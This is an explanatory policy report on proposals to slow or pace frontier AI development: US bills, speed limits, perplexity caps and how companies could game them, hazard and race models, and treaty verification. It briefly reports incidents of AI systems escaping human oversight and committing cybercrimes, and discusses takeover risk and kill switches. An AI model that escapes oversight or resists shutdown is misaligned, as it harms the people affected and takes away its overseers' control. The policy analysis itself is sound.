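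Nobody can safely test whether a finished system could destroy humanity, so the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Officials could test for these abilities much earlier. But the categories are broad. A model that helps engineers improve its own software might count as modifying its functions, so regulators would have to decide how much of each ability to allow.

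The pause's exit rule depends on Congress funding a new department and on that department agreeing on rules. This could take years, since officials needed 38 months to replace the gain-of-function pause of 2014 even though the agencies involved already existed. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports regulation, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

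### Three bills for a federal regulator

Three other proposals would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard to meet, though officials could block a dangerous model |
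| MONITOR Act, December | Independent organisations | A licence for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government standards |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have stopped states from placing new requirements on developers to take steps to prevent catastrophes. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this ban would apply at once and never expire, while the private auditors meant to oversee the companies would take years to establish. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

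Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An approval requirement written into law would be harder for a later president to drop.

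The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would require companies to test a model before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and can lose track of what the model is doing if it escapes the company's controls. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

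The SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. These bounds resemble the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, because officials could change them as they learned more. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

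Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the law would set no routine limits until the main rules started. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

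Staff would be another constraint. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan, argues that a requirement for government assessment is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. A licensing rule could also become a pause that nobody had voted for if an understaffed regulator left models waiting in a queue.

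None of these bills is close to passing. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senators of both parties expected no action, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), which quotes Senator Mark Warner's explanation of the delay to the Associated Press: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

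### A compulsory wait between models

In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days.

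A fixed wait between generations of models slows development proportionally more as research gets faster. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation and must then wait 60 days before starting the next, its cycle grows to 240 days and it advances three-quarters as fast as it would without the wait. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle 90 days, and the company advances a third as fast as it would without the wait. Even if building took almost no time, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four.

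The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". A company might release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. The wait would also end after 90 days regardless of the evidence. If evaluators found a serious problem on day 89, officials would need some other power to keep the model out of use, which is one reason Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

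### Measuring capability by predicting text

Limiting the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure them. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

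To calculate a model's perplexity, a tester gives it a passage one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. If the probabilities for a four-token passage are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, so the model's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid a score below some number until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

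Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better algorithms, which let a model predict text more accurately with the same compute. Testers can also measure perplexity during training, using little compute.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A model can become much better at such tasks without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

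A company could game the test by halving the probability its model gives to every real token and spreading the other half thinly over thousands of nonsense tokens. In the four-token example, perplexity would double to about 5.7 without changing the model's best guess, and the company could remove the change after the test. Regulators could prevent this by testing the original model themselves, but they would have to look for other tricks.

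Even honestly reported perplexity scores may not be comparable if companies divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. One splits it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. The other splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 2², or 4. They predict the passage equally well, but only one might break a limit. Testers can avoid this by scoring each model per character.

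Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these problems to fix because it concerns what perplexity measures, so calculating perplexity more carefully would not help. A perplexity limit alone would slow one route to stronger models but leave another open. A regulator could also test directly what a model can do. Suppose that a perplexity limit flags 60 per cent of dangerous models, skill tests flag 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Restricting any model flagged by either measure would catch 88 per cent of dangerous models. If each measure also flags 10 per cent of safe models, the combination would flag 19 per cent of them.

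This number of false alarms would be a problem if each one stopped a release, but acceptable if each only led to a closer examination. Perplexity therefore makes more sense as one of several quick first checks than as the rule that decides whether a company may proceed. Direct tests also have gaps: the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are still no agreed tests for self-improvement or loss of control.

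### Preparing powers without using them

Governments could also prepare to restrict AI without restricting it yet. The "Radical Optionality" proposal would have them build the powers they might need and hold them in reserve. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has suggested an if-then approach to pacing AI development. A government's if-then commitments could bind every company, unlike those that companies make themselves.

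The earlier worked example shows why this can be attractive. Deploying the technology immediately was worth 8, and a pause certain to reveal whether it was dangerous was worth 9. Suppose the government allows deployment but keeps the power to stop it, and officials have a probability d of stopping a dangerous technology before it does any harm. Deployment is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − d), or 8 + 10d, which is more than the pause is worth if d is above 10 per cent. If officials also had a 5 per cent chance of permanently shutting down a safe technology by mistake, d would have to be above 19 per cent.

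All of this depends on a timely warning and a shutdown that works. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, d is zero and the power is worthless. A shutdown order would also do little against a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

Several American proposals would supply parts of such a reserve. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that responds to them, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Neither would slow anyone down now, but officials would need such measurements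 to operate an if-then rule.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability on a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The requirement to maintain this ability is as important as the power to order its use, because preparing in advance allows a faster response. Britain, for example, could start rationing soon after the Cabinet agreed because officials had already printed the ration books.

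The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained a more detailed emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that an order would last until the risk had passed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The burden would fall on officials who wanted to continue the restriction, whereas in the gain-of-function pauses researchers had to wait until officials produced a new policy.

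Reserve powers have a political weakness, because somebody has to decide to use them. An official might hesitate to shut down the leading American model when the president describes AI as a race the country must win. A law could reduce this problem by naming the test result that triggers a restriction and requiring officials to explain publicly if they do not act on it. But lawmakers would then again face the dispute over which tests to trust.

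### The case against limits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford auditors and licences more easily than new ones, and established developers have asked for much of this regulation. Thresholds based on compute and revenue spare most small companies, but a start-up that wanted to reach the frontier would still pay the full cost of compliance.

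There is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which companies obtain weak rules that keep out stronger ones. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Lawmakers can judge Anthropic's good faith partly by whether its next draft matches these positions.

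Another objection is that limits would help rivals abroad. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and said the United States was far ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. As with a pause by a single company, this objection is weaker against testing or a 60-day wait than against an open-ended pause. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, a short delay would also be safer.

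An agreement would weaken the objection, but none is near. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far the compact is a list of principles without a trigger or an exit rule. An AI agreement would need something like the Montreal Protocol's schedules, reviews and trade bans before a government could rely on its rivals to comply.

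Limits would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and says his bill would not pause all AI systems. A drug researcher who needs a more capable model may still lose months while a regulator tests it. Rules aimed at particular dangers, such as using a model to automate AI research, would delay such users less than a rule that held back every frontier release.

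The broadest objection is that existing evidence does not justify any limits. Sceptics can point out that forecasts of catastrophe remain disputed and that there is no agreed way to measure the abilities most people worry about. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups reply that incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI systems escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, show that the risks are now substantial. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot always control their models, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close, because a system that can break into a computer network may not be able to threaten a whole society.

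This uncertainty matters more for some measures than for others. The recent incidents are enough to justify compulsory reporting, outside tests and a working off switch, because little would be lost if the larger fears proved wrong. A 60-day wait needs a somewhat stronger case. A permanent ban needs by far the strongest, because it has no rule for lifting it and would forgo whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could bring.

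## What slowing AI would buy and what it would cost

Slowing AI development has an immediate downside, because people have to wait for better models. Its benefits depend on how well researchers use the time and on whether rivals slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop, describes four ways the US government could slow the leading companies.

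The group mainly fears that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. It focuses on what it calls takeoff, the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| Option | Example setting | What auditors would check | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody is training stronger models | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
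| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its computing power | Safety research can also make models more capable |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Models must have finished training 9 months earlier | Which models help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | 1% per company per month | How likely the company is to cause a catastrophe | Assessors can be wrong or give in to pressure |

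The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, move on to either the compute shares or the lag, and adopt the risk cap once assessors were ready. Under the compute shares, companies would have to publish their safety work, including most of the code, so a company that secretly used its safety share to make models more capable would be paying for research that its rivals got for free. The nine-month lag is a much longer version of the wait that Amodei proposed. Under the lag, the public would usually have a model before the company used it to build the next one.

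The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap best in principle, because it rewards companies for becoming safer and not just slower. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. But the cap is the easiest option to abuse. An assessor could exaggerate the risk from a company the government disliked, and that bias would be hard to prove, whereas cheating on compute shares is easier to catch.

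To illustrate the cap, the group assumes that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of takeover. It judges that the cap could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the average risk would be roughly 1 per cent per company per month. These probabilities are the group's judgements, not measurements.

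A monthly cap on risk permits more total risk the longer the slowdown lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. Even 1 per cent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

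### Why slowing down is not enough

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) built a mathematical model from these judgements that separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, so it grows over time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger AI model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

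A slowdown by itself reduces neither the monthly hazard from existing models nor the hazard from the steps to stronger ones. Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps to stronger models add 0.10 in total. Over 18 months the hazards add up to 0.28. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^−H, so the chance of catastrophe is 24 per cent. If the same progress takes 30 months, the total hazard rises to 0.40 and the chance to 33 per cent. But if safety researchers use the slower pace to halve both hazards, the total over those 30 months is 0.20 and the chance is 18 per cent.

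In Gan's scenario, compute shares that delay the end of takeoff by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

A year's pause at the start of takeoff is an exception, because it lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Companies have more computing power when they resume, so they pass through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a hurried step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If hurried steps are more dangerous, the pause could increase the risk.

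### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and also promise that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan asks when it could keep both promises.

The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies together, or 1.6 per cent for each. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57. If they had all the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months:

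5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

Takeoff would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay of 12 months extends the limit to 30, so the two promises may be compatible. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take 34 months and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires research productivity of at least 57 per cent of the assumed value.

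This test is generous because it leaves no computing power for building the models, so Gan also works out a policy that a company could follow. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. That power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

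Under that policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the company proceeds at full speed and research is as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The company serves nobody until takeoff ends in month 30, so customers lose all of the value over the first two years, which few companies or customers would accept.

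If safety research is as productive as assumed, the company can reach the same 8 per cent risk with a smaller loss to customers. It spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives customers 39 per cent of its computing power. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

The assumed productivity of safety research is the weakest part of these results. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a risk cap would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, which implies that a month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If that judgement was too optimistic, so is Gan's figure. The policy also depends on early safety research staying useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete during takeoff, research would have to be more productive than Gan's estimate.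 Gan also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when takeoff does.

Many people would also start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk does not change how productive safety research must be, provided the ceiling falls in proportion, but it does mean that a year of delay would prevent much less expected harm.

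### When the extra time is worth most

Under Gan's main assumptions, a company should do the extra safety research at the start of takeoff, because what it learns then protects all later models. Others would wait, including the philosopher Bostrom, who expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system with roughly human-level abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

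In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues against short, early pauses because preparation is most useful in a "critical window" just before a dangerous ability appears. A six-month pause that ends before this window delays the window without lengthening it.

Gan tested a 12-month pause under assumptions more favourable to waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Pausing then reduces the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. In this example, when the pause starts matters much less than whether it happens.

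The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to pause later may fail because a government may change its mind, or because people may not agree that AI has reached the chosen milestone until it is well past it. The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to begin now, but all support trying milder measures immediately so that officials learn how to run them.

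### Lives and benefits lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

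(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is usually a few years at most, or little to none if the initial risk is low. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch in most cases, because waiting barely reduces the risk while people keep dying.

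If superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day, a year's delay would lead to roughly 62 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day. That is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a delay lowers the risk by many times that amount. But if the risk started at 5 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the first year of delay would lower it by only 0.5 points.

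Delay would probably do less harm than this count suggests, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach patients, as Bostrom notes. He also counts only people alive today. Counting future generations would favour much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all their lives. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. A defender replied that it covered one part of a fuller moral view and was not meant as a final judgement.

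Waiting would also hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, while young and healthy people can wait longer for it to become safer.

### Computing power that piles up

During a pause, companies keep installing chips and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods, so progress can jump when the pause ends. In Gan's model, a company that pauses for the first 12 months of takeoff and then goes back to using half its computing power for development reaches the final milestone only about five months late, because it passes through the later stages faster.

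A pause should therefore have an end date and limit the pace of development afterward. Gan recommends that the company use its extra computing power for safety research and keep to the original pace. If it used that power for development instead, it would lose much of the extra time in the most dangerous stages.

As felipecalerof argues, the build-up also makes a pause harder to enforce. Reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each gains more by breaking the rules. Instead of a pause, felipecalerof would limit and tax the computing power companies use for AI research, and adjust the limits as evidence arrives. Some progress would continue, which would reduce the pressure.

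### A rival that keeps going

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how both estimates could be true. A follower learns partly by copying the leader's methods and training on the output of its models. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If the follower was getting about four times as much progress from copying as from its own research when the leader stopped, catching up would take twice as long as the original lead.

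Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect an American pause to provide only around six months of extra time. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and measures against copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, although the company would also benefit commercially if its models were harder for rivals to copy.

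A rule that makes the leading country safer can make the world less safe if its rival keeps racing. Gan simulated this with a rival that learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger everywhere, for example by defending others against dangerous AI.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries continue to the end |
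|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on development and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader near the end of takeoff. The follower then almost catches up while both have very dangerous models. A leader could avoid this by doing its safety research first. The right-hand column is more worrying because no American policy in it brings the risk below 86 per cent. If finishing first does not remove the danger from other countries' AI, the United States needs China to slow down or become much safer too.

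### When two rivals would both stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether a country would gain by racing, whatever its rival did, depends on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would gain in any case.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured in safe wins.

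Suppose that the states are equally capable and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

The two choices are equal when C, the harm from a catastrophe, is about 1.6. If leaders think the harm would be lower, both sides race. If they think it would be above about 8.9, each side pauses even if the other races. Between these values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because racing is then less likely to decide the winner.

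A large lead can make agreement harder. If C is 3 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides race or both pause, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The follower still races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The model undermines the claim that racing is always in a country's interest, but it is weaker evidence that a moratorium is near. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence is polls, expert statements and summits, which do not show how presidents would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model also assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, whereas in Gan's work, whether it does depends on what safety researchers achieve.

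### What a treaty would have to control

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Some well-known models already exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

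Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. Governments would also use purchase records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to search for existing chips.

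The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine its limits on chips, as they undermine any fixed compute threshold. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the agreement working.

They also admit the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that a government could abuse. But they think unrestricted development would concentrate power even more, because a few people might control the first superintelligence. This reply is strongest for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Others would see the draft as imposing immediate surveillance on chips and scientists to prevent a distant danger.

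The draft is vague about when the restrictions would end. They might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on what works, and once there are strong controls on misuse. A coalition that could not agree whether these conditions had been met might keep the halt indefinitely, or abandon it before the danger had passed.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

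A joint pause can last longer than one country's pause because neither side falls behind. If finishing first ends the danger, a two-year joint pause reduces the risk in Gan's scenario to 7 per cent. But each country has to be able to discover the other's secret programme and respond before the other overtakes it.

The time a follower would need to catch up with the paused leader by cheating shrinks during the pause, even while both countries obey. Chips keep accumulating, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the scenario, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts after two years needs less than six.

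Gan uses a second game to estimate how long an agreement could last. Each country gets 2.5 if both obey and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other side resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent.

Inspectors have to do this before the cheater catches up. The less time that takes, the more intensively they must monitor, which costs more.

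| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, the agreement is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing, so neither would keep to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and can check that they do, the agreement lasts about 25 months. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year international pause.

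Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the number of months is not a forecast. When Gan used the scenario's own, higher risks, the agreement worked only between about month 6 and month 10. Before month 6, racing was so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume development, and the follower would know it. Many governments would also find a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat too low.

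The dates are less reliable than the conclusion that time to respond shrinks as computing power grows. That conclusion suggests that an agreement should limit new chips or tighten inspections each year, and that countries should prepare before they need to act. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 11 months instead of 19 if a country takes two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures now. Neither country would have to slow AI development while inspectors worked out how to check a data centre.
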